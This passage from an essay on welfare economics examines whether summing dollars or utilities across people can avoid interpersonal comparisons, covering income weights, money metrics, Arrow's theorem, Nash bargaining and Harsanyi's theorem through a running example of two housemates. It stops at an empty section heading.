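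This happens in general when a policy only redistributes the same goods and prices change. At the new prices, people's old bundles cost the same in total as their new ones. But each person can usually reach their old level of satisfaction for less than the old bundle costs, by buying more of what has become relatively cheap. Total income is therefore more than enough to bring everyone to their old level of satisfaction, as long as prices don't change again.

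In a 1990 review, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson argued against using the sum of compensating variations at all. When prices change, the sum ranks states consistently only if people's preferences are so similar that rich and poor would spend an extra dollar in the same way. They also objected that the sum takes no account of who gains and who loses. Ana and Ben can ignore Boadway's paradox because their choice about the spare room does not affect the price of pianos, but the objection about who gains and loses still applies.

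### How much Ben's dollar should count

Once there is a price in dollars for each person's gain, it is possible to work out the exchange rate between Ana's and Ben's utils that a sum of money implies. On the scales from the first section, moving from B to A gives Ana 0.9 of her utils, for which she would pay $900. One of her utils is therefore worth $1,000. The same move costs Ben one of his utils, which he prices at $300. Adding unweighted dollars thus treats one of Ana's utils as equal to

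1,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 3.33

of Ben's. That is well above the threshold of 10/9 (about 1.11), so they get the piano.

Bernoulli's logarithmic formula suggests giving Ben a welfare weight of 4, which means multiplying his gains and losses by 4 before adding them to Ana's. He has a quarter of her income, so by that formula an extra dollar adds four times as much to his utility as to hers. His $300 then counts as $1,200, which exceeds Ana's $900, so they should build the workshop. The exchange rate falls to 1,000 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.83. At a weight of 3, his $300 would count as $900 and the two options would tie.

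The weight of 4 depends on an assumption as well as on Ana's and Ben's incomes. In the formula u = b log(income), the constant b makes no difference to one person's choices. We can learn from Ana's choices among gambles whether her curve is logarithmic, but not whether her b is larger than Ben's. Dividing her income by his gives the right weight only if the two constants are equal, so that doubling a person's income does as much for Ben as for Ana. If doubling Ana's income did twice as much for her as doubling Ben's did for him, Ben's weight would be only 2, and the piano would win by $300.

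Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid this comparison, because the unweighted sum gives Ben a weight of 1. With logarithmic utility, that weight is correct only if Ana's b is four times Ben's. Doubling her income would then do four times as much for her as doubling his does for him, which nobody has any reason to believe. Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that economists who use compensation tests to avoid comparing people still compare them, by assuming that an extra dollar adds the same amount to anyone's well-being, however rich the person is.

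Someone who adds dollars could reply that the total is meant to measure only dollars, not well-being. The total then involves no comparison of utility, but it also gives no reason to choose the piano. To conclude that the option with the larger total is the better choice, the group needs some view about why Ana's dollar should count as much as Ben's.

### The weights that governments use

The British government now publishes explicit weights. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual for appraising public spending, the weight for an income group is

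(median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3,

after an adjustment for the number of adults and children in each household. The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. An exponent of 1 matches the logarithm, and a higher one puts more weight on the poor. The national median cancels out when two groups are compared, so on this formula a dollar to Ben would count for 4^1.3, or about 6.1, times as much as a dollar to Ana.

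The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, introduced similar weights in a 2023 revision of its guidance, Circular A-4. The revision recommended an exponent of 1.4, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). The table applies each exponent to Ana and Ben.

| Exponent | Weight on Ben's dollars, relative to Ana's | Ben's $300 counts as | Exchange rate r | Choice |
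|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 1 | $300 | 3.33 | A |
| 1 (logarithm) | 4 | $1,200 | 0.83 | B |
| 1.3 (Green Book) | 6.1 | $1,819 | 0.55 | B |
| 1.4 (2023 Circular A-4) | 7.0 | $2,089 | 0.48 | B |

Any exponent above about 0.79 favours the workshop, so Ana and Ben would not need to agree on an exact figure. In closer cases they would need to, and the Treasury itself uses more than one figure. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an exponent of 1.0 when weighing present against future benefits, though it mentions estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It attributes the 1.3 to a 2008 study by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, who looked at how people on different incomes rate their own happiness. Their method assumes that a step up the rating scale means roughly the same increase in happiness for different people, so the estimate itself depends on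 a comparison between people.

The Green Book also treats the same pound in two ways. In its chapter on costs and benefits, it explains that moving money from one person to another does not in itself make society better or worse off, since the payer's cost equals the recipient's benefit. In the next chapter, it explains that £1,000 is worth more to a low-income household than to a high-income one. HM Treasury leaves officials to reconcile the two by requiring them to show estimates with and without weights. That seems a sensible precaution, because it lets ministers see when the weights have changed the result.

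Officials have rarely used the weights. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 cost-benefit analyses of policies proposed from 2016 to 2020, leaving out public spending and taxation. It found weights in five of the 489 British analyses and in none of the American or European Union ones, although the Green Book had encouraged weighting since 2003. One of the five assessed a discount on energy bills for poor households. That analysis counted a pound to the poorest tenth of households as £5.30 and a pound to the richest tenth as 30p, but apparently didn't examine who would bear the cost.

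Two others assessed increases in the minimum wage. Officials weighted the gains to workers but not the costs to businesses, so the 2019 analysis showed a benefit of £922 million against a cost of £709 million. A comparison like this tends to favour almost any transfer to people on low incomes. To judge the policy by their own standard, the officials would have had to trace the £709 million to the owners, customers or other workers who would ultimately pay it, and weight those losses too.

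US agencies had little time to use the weights. The revised Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. It allowed agencies to treat weighted estimates as their main result if they also gave "traditionally weighted" ones, meaning estimates that give everyone's dollar the same weight. OMB then rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version in a memorandum that the White House lists under 12 February 2025. The 2003 version encourages agencies to describe who gains and who loses but, as Cecot and colleagues point out, does not mention weights.

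### When dollars can be added without contradiction

Scitovsky's and Boadway's paradoxes both disappear if everyone has quasilinear preferences, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else that person has. Each person's utility can then take the form

u = v(option) + money,

where v gives the option's value to that person in dollars. For Ana, v is $900 higher for A than for B, and for Ben it is $300 lower. The two utilities therefore add up to $600 more under A. If she pays him $200, her utility falls by 200, his rises by 200, and the total stays the same. Since no transfer can change the total, no transfer can make B pass the test against A. Buying and selling prices also coincide, and so do compensating and equivalent variations.

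Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, regard utilities of this form as comparable between people because one more unit of the same good adds the same number to everyone's utility. They do not claim that the numbers describe how anyone feels. Using the same good for everyone makes dollar totals consistent, but it does not show that a dollar matters equally to Ana and Ben. Multiplying Ben's function by 4 gives 4v + 4 × money, which represents the same preferences, and adding that to Ana's utility favours the workshop.

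Quasilinear preferences also imply that a person's price for something does not depend on income. In the previous section, however, Ana's price for the piano rose tenfold with her wealth. For small sums, the assumption is close enough to true for each person separately, but a dollar may still do far more for Ben than for Ana.

The best-known voting scheme based on dollar values depends on the same assumption. If Ana and Ben just announced what each option was worth to them, both would have a reason to exaggerate. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a remedy in the early 1970s. Each person submits a bid, the option with the larger total wins, and anyone whose bid changed the result pays the amount by which it made the others worse off. If Ana honestly bids $900 for A and Ben honestly bids $300 for B, A wins. B would have won without Ana's bid, so she pays $300, the value Ben lost. The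 money must go to an outsider such as the landlord, because if Ben received it, he could profit by raising his bid.

Neither of them can do better by lying. Ana would have to bid below $300 to avoid paying, and she would then save $300 but lose a piano worth $900 to her. Ben could win by bidding more than $900, but he would have to pay $900 for a workshop he values at $300.

The scheme succeeds in getting people to reveal what they would pay, but that amount depends on how much money they have. As Pivato points out, the scheme favours the rich, and a wealthy minority can buy the policy it wants by bidding enough. Ben would pay 1% of his income to have the workshop instead of the piano, while Ana would pay 0.75% of hers to have the piano. Ben loses the room because he is poorer. With Ana's income and his own tastes, he would bid $1,200 and win.

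### Money metrics

Another approach uses money to measure a person's whole situation rather than a single change. A money metric is the income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. Features of life that have no price, such as the spare room, must also be fixed at a reference level. If the reference is option B at today's prices, Ana's metric is $120,000 under B and $120,907 under A, while Ben's is $30,000 under B and $29,700 under A. The total is $607 higher under A.

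This method has some advantages over the compensation tests. A person's money metric rises exactly when they move to a situation they prefer, so it is a utility function. Because every state gets a single total, calculated from the same reference, ranking the states by these totals cannot produce a cycle.

But they depend on the reference prices. In the earlier market, Ana spends three quarters of her money on apples and Ben spends a quarter of his on them, both fruits cost $1, and each person has $100. If those prices are the reference, both people's metrics are 100. If the reference price of apples is $1.40 instead, Ana's metric is 128.7 and Ben's is 108.8, so she appears better off. If it is 71 cents, hers is 77.3 and his is 91.8, so he appears better off. Their incomes, goods and tastes are the same in all three calculations.

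The economist Paul Samuelson helped develop the money metric, but in a 1974 passage that Caradonna and Raines quote, he called summing it across people as a measure of welfare a "perversion" and urged economists to resist the temptation. A plain sum has the same fault as a sum of willingness to pay, since $100 on Ana's metric offsets $100 on Ben's. In 1988, Blackorby and Donaldson showed that, for some preferences, a person's money metric rises faster and faster as she receives more goods, so the sum can be highest when one person has nearly everything. Caradonna and Raines also give an example in which adding money metrics reverses the ranking of two tax reforms.

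*Who's Afraid of Aggregating Money Metrics?* (2018), by Kristof Bosmans, Koen Decancq and Erwin Ooghe, defends the method with principles that lead to combining people's money metrics. The central principle approves a transfer from a richer to a poorer person as long as it doesn't make the overall distribution less efficient. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about extreme inequality, because one can favour equality without favouring a transfer that wastes much of what it moves. The principle also allows more weight to be given to people whose metrics are low, unlike a plain sum.

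But the defence still needs a reason to treat two people with the same metric as equally well off. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start from the principle that people with the same circumstances and the same preferences have the same level of well-being, which they find compelling. This principle implies that the lukewarm person and the passionate one from the first section, who have identical preferences, are equally well off in the same circumstances. It may be the fairest assumption available for practical policy, but people's preferences do not show that it is true.

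Using money metrics also doesn't settle the choice of room, because Ana and Ben would still have to choose between adding the metrics and adding their logarithms. If they add the logarithms, B has the higher total, because Ana's proportional gain of about 0.75% is smaller than Ben's proportional loss of 1%.

### The case for adding unweighted dollars

People who add unweighted dollars can concede most of this and still defend the practice by its long-run results. Friedman writes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the economist Alfred Marshall, a utilitarian, offered the dollar total only as an imperfect guide to total utility. The usual argument for the guide is that a government makes thousands of decisions, so someone who loses from one road will gain from another, and nearly everyone should come out ahead if each project's dollar benefits exceed its costs.

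This argument works well when people's incomes are similar, but it can fail completely when they are not. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a long series of household decisions, and each decision is worth either 0.5% or 1% of his or her own income to each of them, at random. Ana's stake is then $600 or $1,200, and Ben's is $150 or $300. She wins every time, even when the decision matters twice as much to him as a share of his income. Repetition evens out random gains and losses, but Ana's higher income gives her the same advantage in every decision.

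A better defence is that redistribution should be left to the tax system. Choosing the workshop would be a wasteful way to help Ben, since Ana would lose a piano she values at $900 so that he could have something he values at $300. If they choose the piano and she pays him $600, she is $300 better off than with the workshop and he is $297 better off. Even someone who gives Ben's dollars four times the weight of Ana's should prefer that arrangement. Both would still be better off if almost half of the $600 were lost before it reached Ben. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should therefore leave redistribution to the income tax. Rules that favour the poor reduce people's reward for earning more, as taxes do, and also lead to worse decisions about whatever the rules govern.

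The defence succeeds whenever the transfer takes place. But if Ana won't pay, they are choosing between the piano without payment and the workshop, and with a weight of 4 the workshop wins by $300. A transport department that cannot change anyone's taxes must also compare its options without compensation. Income taxes also depend on what people earn, so the poor families beside Adler's machine get nothing extra for their damaged lungs. A general tax cut for people on low incomes would mostly go to people who live elsewhere.

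Adler himself, writing with Eric Posner, defends cost-benefit analysis on narrower grounds. Officials have limited knowledge and sometimes pursue their own aims, so a rule that others can check may lead to better results than an instruction to do whatever is best overall. Adding dollars is such a rule, and it works reasonably well where money does about as much for the winners as for the losers. Weights based on income would also be easy to check, but officials would have to know who gains and who loses. Cecot and colleagues found that only three of 907 analyses calculated the net benefit to any particular group. Where that information is missing and nothing suggests that one side is richer, unweighted dollars may be the best that officials can do. This defense doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who know each other's incomes.

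Leaving redistribution to the tax system doesn't remove the need to compare people either. Legislators who decide how much to take from people on $120,000 and give to people on $30,000 must judge how much a dollar matters to each. If they have set taxes so well that moving another dollar would do no good, officials can reasonably add unweighted dollars everywhere else. But legislators can set taxes that well only by making this comparison first.

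## How far a group can get without comparing its members

Every way of adding money across people turned out to involve comparing them. A group might try to avoid this by using only each person's own preferences. Those preferences rule out options C and D, but Ana prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A, so the group needs some other reason to choose between A and B if it won't compare Ana with Ben.

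### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any procedure could turn people's separate rankings into one ranking for the group. He assumed that nobody can measure utility in any sense that matters for welfare, so the procedure can use only the rankings. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives the conditions in the form that economists now use. The group's ranking must be complete and transitive, like a rational person's. The procedure must produce such a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings, and it must respect the Pareto condition. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, nobody can be a dictator, someone whose strict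 preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people.

Majority voting shows what goes wrong. Suppose a third housemate, Chloe, moves in. She dislikes rooms with two purposes, so she ranks C (the workshop) first, A (the piano) second and B (the workshop with a keyboard) last. Suppose also that Ben has taken up the keyboard and now slightly prefers B to C. Leaving D aside, their rankings are as follows.

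| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the household has no best option, and the result depends on which vote it holds last. Arrow thought the US Congress had recently been in this position over federal aid to schools, when it had to choose between no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools. He also pointed out that the compensation test has the same defect, since Scitovsky had shown that two states can each count as an improvement on the other.

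### Why no other procedure does better

No cleverer voting rule can avoid the cycle. To see why, suppose a rule lets Ana and Ben overrule Chloe on one pair of options, B and C, so that the household ranks B above C whenever they do and she does not.

This power extends to every other pair. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank A above B and B above C, while Chloe puts B last. All three prefer A to B, so by the Pareto condition the household does too. It ranks B above C because Ana and Ben do. By transitivity it must then rank A above C, however Chloe ranks those two. By independence, the household's ranking of A and C cannot depend on where anyone puts B, so it must rank A above C whenever Ana and Ben both do. The same reasoning covers the remaining pairs.

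If a group of two or more has this power, some smaller group within it does too. In the table, Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so the household ranks B above C. If it also ranks A above C, it sides with Ana against both of the others. If it doesn't, then C is at least as good as A, so B must be above A, and only Ben prefers B to A. Either way, one person has overruled two on some pair of options, and by the previous step that person can overrule them on every pair. The same argument works for any group of two or more that has the power. The whole household has it, because it gets its way when it is unanimous, so repeating the argument leads to smaller and smaller groups until one person, a dictator, has the power alone.

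If two people refuse to let either overrule the other and treat every disagreement as a tie, they may not get a consistent group ranking. In an example from *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, both people prefer X to Y, but one ranks Z below both and the other ranks it above both. The pair would then be indifferent between X and Z and between Z and Y, yet prefer X to Y, which no transitive ranking allows.

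### Giving up independence

Since the proof relies so heavily on independence, many theorists would abandon that condition. The best-known rule without it is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With four options, each person gives three points to the best, two to the next, one to the third and none to the worst, and tied options share their points equally. Suppose Chloe has moved out and Ben is again indifferent between B and C. Ana gives 3 points to A, 2 to D, 1 to B and 0 to C. Ben gives 2.5 each to B and C and 0.5 each to A and D. A and B tie at 3.5 points.

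If the landlord withdraws D, which neither person was going to choose, B beats A by 2.5 to 2. If he withdraws C instead, A beats B by 2.5 to 2. Neither person has changed their mind about A or B, but a landlord who wanted a particular result could get it by deciding which option that neither would choose to leave in. Independence would prevent this, which is a strong reason to want it.

Independence, however, also forbids using information that may matter. When D is present, we know that Ana ranks two options above B, which might be a sign that she dislikes B a good deal. Most social choice theorists now think a group can escape Arrow's theorem either by comparing people's welfare or by dropping independence. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, accepts this but argues that dropping independence helps only because it allows another kind of comparison. The Borda count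 treats one step in Ana's ranking as equal to one step in Ben's, whatever those steps mean to them. Stretching everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them is a similar device. Baccelli's argument seems right, and it means that anyone who uses the Borda count because utilities can't be compared between people still has to explain why steps in a ranking are the right thing to compare.

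### Why measuring amounts is no help by itself

Arrow's procedure uses only people's rankings of the options. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not remove the impossibility if one person's utility still can't be compared with another's.

The reason is again independence. When the household ranks A and B, it may use only the numbers for A and B. Ana's are 1 and 0.1, but a change of scale can turn these into 7 and 6, or 1,000 and −3, or any other two numbers with the larger one first, so they show only that she prefers A. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, observe that comparing one gain with another takes at least three measurements. A change of scale preserves the ratios between Ana's gains, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot use her number for C when ranking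 A and B.

Sen kept independence and let the procedure compare people's utilities. As the first section explained, a comparison is meaningful only if it still holds after every change of scale that alters nothing real. A rule must likewise rank the options the same way before and after any such change, so the more changes are allowed, the less information about utility the rule can use. The table gives the main classes from List's survey. In it, u is a person's utility, b is positive, and a subscript i means that the number may differ from person to person.

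| What the utilities measure | Changes the rule must ignore | Comparisons that keep their meaning | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order only | any change that keeps each person's order | none | No |
| Each person's amounts | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | none | No |
| Order, on a shared scale | the same order-keeping change for everyone | levels | Yes |
| Amounts, in a shared unit | aᵢ + buᵢ | units | Yes |
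| Amounts, with a shared unit and zero | a + buᵢ | levels and units | Yes |
| Amounts from a meaningful zero | bᵢuᵢ | who is above or below zero | Yes |

A meaningful zero is a dividing line, for instance between pleasure and pain. List counts "Ana is above the line and Ben is below it" as a comparison between them. He finds that a rule meeting Arrow's conditions exists for a class in his survey exactly when some kind of comparison is meaningful in that class. But a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions and still be one that no one would want. For example, a household that knew how each person ranked the options, and who was above the line under each, could choose the option that puts the most people above it and let Ana break ties.

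### Favouring the worst off, or adding up

Comparing levels or units allows more attractive rules. Suppose the household can compare levels and knows that Ben is worse off than Ana whatever happens to the room, because he is ill and lonely. It could adopt the leximin rule, which chooses the option that is best for the worst-off person and breaks ties by what is best for the next worst off. Ben is indifferent between B and C, and Ana prefers B, so they get B, the workshop with the keyboard. If Ana were worse off, they would get the piano.

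If the household can compare units of utility but not levels, it can add Ana's utility to Ben's, and the result depends on the exchange rate between their units. Ben's illness has no effect on this result unless it changes how much he would gain from the workshop.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that these two rules follow from nearly the same assumptions. Both require independence, a slightly stronger Pareto condition (an option is better if it benefits someone and hurts nobody), and anonymity, which means that swapping people's positions makes no difference. If only units are comparable, only the sum satisfies these assumptions. If only levels are comparable, a further assumption is needed, that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. That leaves leximin and its mirror image, which favours the best off, and a minimal requirement of fairness excludes the mirror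 image. Caradonna and Raines have since adapted this method of proof to utilities measured in units of a common good.

The first of these results assumes that units are comparable and levels are not, which already prevents the rule from considering who is worse off. It therefore doesn't prove that groups should add utilities. Someone who thinks that Ben's illness gives him a stronger claim should reject the assumption. If both kinds of comparison are possible, the household could count the utility of whoever is worse off twice. This rule also meets Arrow's conditions, and it needs levels to identify that person and units to weigh the utilities. Leximin has the opposite weakness. If Ben slightly preferred the workshop and a thousand healthier housemates badly wanted the piano, he would still get the workshop. The two economists called this a dictatorship of a rank instead of a person. They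 doubted that anyone able to make one kind of comparison would be unable to make the other, and thought that full comparability was the natural assumption.

Pivato's more basic worry is that the theorems assume some comparison is possible and then work out which rules it permits, so anyone who denies the assumption can ignore the conclusion. Someone who accepts the assumption still has to find out whether Ana's util is worth more than 10/9 of Ben's. The classification shows what a group must know before it can use a rule, but doesn't explain how anyone could know it.

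### Bargaining

Ana and Ben could stop looking for the best option and try to reach an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out what agreement two people should expect if they are fully rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. His method gives each person's utility a meaningful zero, as in the last row of the table, but does not need a common unit.

The zero is whatever happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the landlord would then leave the room bare, which Ana thinks is exactly as bad as C and Ben thinks is exactly as bad as A. The bare room then scores 0 on both of their existing scales. Their units are still arbitrary, so multiplying either person's numbers by a positive constant must not change the agreement. Nash let agreements include lotteries between options, and he required three more things.

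- **Efficiency:** they don't settle on an agreement if another would be better for both.
- **Symmetry:** if the set of possible utilities looks the same from both sides, they get equal utilities.
- **Contraction:** if they would settle on some agreement, they still settle on it when other possible agreements are no longer available.

The contraction condition is also often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it concerns which options are available, while Arrow's condition concerns how a group ranks two options.

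Nash proved that only one rule meets these requirements. The two people should choose the agreement with the largest product of their utilities, measured from the zero. If Ana and Ben agree on a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, her expected utility is

p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p,

and his is 1 − p. The product (0.1 + 0.9p)(1 − p) is largest when 0.8 − 1.8p = 0, so p = 4/9. They should put five slips marked "workshop with keyboard" and four marked "piano" in a hat and draw one. Ana's expected utility is 0.5 and Ben's is 5/9.

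This example shows how the proof works. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 2 and Ben's by 9/5 makes the lottery worth 1 to each of them. A then gives Ana 2 and Ben 0, and B gives Ana 0.2 and Ben 1.8. Both pairs add up to 2, and no other option or lottery adds up to more. Suppose there were a larger problem in which they could have any two utilities, from zero upwards, that add up to 2 or less. Ana and Ben would be in the same position, so by symmetry and efficiency they would settle on 1 each. The real problem is this larger one with some agreements removed, such as those that give Ben more than 1.8. The lottery is still available, so by contraction they still choose it.

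Now suppose we measure Ana's utilities in a unit one tenth the size, which makes all her numbers ten times larger. The product becomes (1 + 9p)(1 − p), which is ten times its old value for every p, so it is still largest at p = 4/9. The sum of utilities was higher for the workshop on the original scales, but it is now higher for the piano, by 10 to 2. Nash's rule therefore gives Ana and Ben an answer that does not depend on an arbitrary unit.

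It does so by finding an exchange rate among the available options. In the proof, one of Ana's utils became 2 and one of Ben's became 9/5, so hers is worth 10/9 of his. This is the rate at which the totals for A and B are equal. The rate would be 10/9 whether Ana was passionate about music or lukewarm about everything, as long as she would accept the same lotteries.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, keep most of Nash's conditions but replace contraction, and also arrive at a single rule. It gives each person the same fraction of the best result they could have hoped for. For Ana and Ben, this raises the chance of the piano from 4/9 to 9/19 and gives both an expected utility of 10/19. The difference is small here, but a group that uses bargaining to avoid a dispute about comparisons may end up in one about these conditions.

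### The importance of having something to fall back on

Nash's rule needs no common unit, but its result depends on what happens if Ana and Ben disagree. Suppose the landlord would fit D, the music room with only the keyboard, if they can't agree. Ana would then get 0.5 without Ben's cooperation, and the rule maximises (0.9p − 0.4)(1 − p). The chance of the piano rises to 13/18, or about 72%. If the landlord would instead toss a coin between the bare workshop and leaving the room empty, Ben would get 0.5 without Ana's cooperation, and the chance falls to 7/36, or about 19%. The four options and both people's preferences are the same throughout. The rule therefore also fails Arrow's independence condition, because a third outcome affects how the group chooses between A and B.

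Money makes the difficulty more serious. Suppose someone offers Ana and Ben $60,000 to share if they can agree how to split it. Nash noted that if each person's utility rises in proportion to money, they should take equal amounts. But Ana's income is $120,000 and Ben's is $30,000. If Bernoulli's logarithmic curve describes both of them, the product of their gains in utility is largest when she gets about $32,800 and he gets about $27,200. Ben gets less because he is poorer, so the first part of any share makes such a large difference to him that he would rather accept a smaller sum than risk getting nothing. Someone who instead added their utilities, counting a doubling of income as equally good for both, would give Ben the whole $60,000.

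The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that sharing things out according to people's power to threaten one another has nothing to do with justice. A defender of Nash could answer that his theory only predicts what bargainers will do. D'Aspremont and Gevers make a similar distinction when they say they are concerned with judgements about welfare, not the decisions of committees. But Nash also called the agreements "fair bargains", and other writers have used his rule to advise arbitrators.

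Contractarians, who think that moral rules are the terms rational people would accept for living together, have a better answer. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a person has reason to keep to an arrangement only if it leaves them better off than they would be without it. On this view, if Ana could have the keyboard in the music room without Ben's help, a rule that offers her less gives her no reason to cooperate, however much it would benefit him. Gauthier also excluded advantages gained by making others worse off, so Ana could not improve her position by threatening to burn Ben's tools.

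This reply deals well with threats but is less convincing about the $60,000, since Ana did not make Ben poor and her higher income still gets her a larger share. Gauthier could accept that result and say that Ben has no complaint, because he gains $27,200. Anyone who finds the result unfair seems to be assuming that the money matters more to Ben, which is a unit comparison. So Ana and Ben can use bargaining to work out what they have reason to agree to from their starting points, but not whether those starting points are fair. Pivato also notes that some attractive principles for bargaining lead to rules that do need comparisons.

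### Should a fair agreement involve a lottery?

Another objection to Nash's rule concerns the hat with nine slips. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that an arbitrator acting for a group should choose among lotteries as a rational individual does, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Such an arbitrator values a lottery at an average of the values of its prizes, so never more highly than the best prize. Yet Nash's rule prefers the lottery between A and B to both A and B. If lotteries were not allowed, the product would be 0.1 for B and 0 for the other three options, so Ana and Ben would choose B. Allowing lotteries should not make B worse, but under Nash's rule they would then choose the lottery instead. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has the same feature.

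Peitler turns this into two conditions. Anything a group chooses when lotteries are unavailable must still be among its choices when they become available. And if two options are both among its choices, so is any lottery between them. He adds efficiency, a form of symmetry, the requirement that each person's unit makes no difference, and a weaker version of contraction, which requires the choice to stay the same after options are removed only if each person's best possible result is still available. The only rule that satisfies all six conditions sets each person's utility at 0 for failing to agree and at 1 for their best possible result, then picks the largest sum. This is a bargaining version of relative utilitarianism. With a bare room as the fallback, Ana's and Ben's numbers are already on these scales, so B wins by 1.1 to 1, with no draw.

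The fallback still matters because, if the landlord would fit D, Ana will refuse B. The possible agreements between A and B then range from the certain piano down to a 4/9 chance of it, where she is no better off than with D. All of these agreements tie under Peitler's rule. Peitler also describes a version that weights people differently to represent differences in bargaining power.

When two people need the same indivisible object, many people will feel that tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them, because each gets a chance. Peitler replies that a toss may be attractive for reasons compatible with his conditions. People may care about how a decision is reached, in which case losing a public coin toss is a different outcome from being passed over. A toss can also break a tie, or stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, he supposes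 that nobody cares about procedures and the arbitrator is unbiased, and imagines a machine that destroys the object with probability c and otherwise gives it to one of the two at random. Under Nash's rule, the arbitrator would use the machine for any c below 1, even 99%, because giving the object directly to either person makes the product zero.

That is a strong argument against Nash's rule. It gives less support to Peitler's, under which giving both people a chance doesn't justify even a one-in-a-million risk. Someone could reasonably think an equal chance is worth giving up a little for, but not nearly everything. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. But arbitrators usually have a contract to apply, and one side may be right about what it requires.

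All these bargaining rules ignore the units of people's utilities, and Peitler acknowledges that this is sometimes a mistake. If one person values an object at $100 and another values it at $50, it seems reasonable to give it to the first, but a rule that ignores units must treat them as if both valued it at $50. When the units carry information, he therefore drops the requirement to ignore them, restores the full contraction condition, and shows that the group should maximise the plain sum of utilities. If the utilities are sums of money, the plain sum is the economist's total surplus, which is the unweighted dollar total again. An arbitrator who used it for Ana and Ben would have to defend counting her dollar the same as his.

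## Groups that maximise expected utility: Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Peitler's arbitrator ranks lotteries by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as a rational individual would. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed the same standard for groups long before, without considering bargaining or what happens if people fail to agree. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that any group that meets this standard and respects its members' unanimous preferences must rank its options by a weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem is probably the best-known modern argument for adding utilities, but it does not determine the weights, so Ana and Ben could follow it and still end up with either room.

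### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions. Ana and Ben must each rank lotteries in line with the axioms, and so must the household as a whole. The household must also apply the Pareto condition to lotteries. If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the household, and if one of them prefers a lottery that the other likes at least as well, the household prefers it too. It follows that

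household's utility = α × Ana's utility + β × Ben's utility,

where α and β are positive weights. (A constant may come on top, but it makes no difference to any choice.)

Arrow's impossibility doesn't arise here, because Harsanyi takes Ana's and Ben's preferences as they are and asks only which household rankings fit them.

### Why the household has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem for two people sharing out fruit, and their argument also works for the spare room. As before, we suppose that the landlord could leave the room bare, which gives Ana and Ben a utility of 0 each. We also set the household's utility for the bare room to 0, and call its utility for A (the piano) α and its utility for C (the workshop) β. We can find its utility for B, the workshop with the keyboard, by comparing two lotteries.

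| Lottery | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% B, 50% bare room | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5% A, 50% C, 45% bare room | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben are both indifferent between these lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the household is indifferent too. Since it ranks lotteries by expected utility,

0.5 × U(B) = 0.05α + 0.5β, and so U(B) = 0.1α + β.

This is α times Ana's utility for B plus β times Ben's. The same method works for any other option, because a half chance of it is as good for both people as some mixture of A, C and the bare room. Both weights are positive because Ana prefers A to the bare room while Ben is indifferent, and Ben prefers C to the bare room while Ana is indifferent.

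The argument can also be pictured as a map. Each lottery is a point, with Ana's expected utility increasing to the east and Ben's to the north, and the height of the ground is the household's utility. The Pareto condition implies that lotteries at the same point have the same height. The axioms imply that a lottery between two points lies on the straight line joining them, and that the height changes at a steady rate along that line. The ground is therefore a tilted plane, which rises by α for each unit east and β for each unit north.

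*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that he assumed, without saying so, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Later proofs drop this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same group ranking. Suppose Chloe moves back in and her utility for every option equals Ana's plus Ben's. A household that gives all three a weight of 1 ranks the options as it would if it gave Ana and Ben 3 each and Chloe −1, so nobody could tell from its choices whether Chloe's weight was positive or negative.

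### What the theorem leaves open

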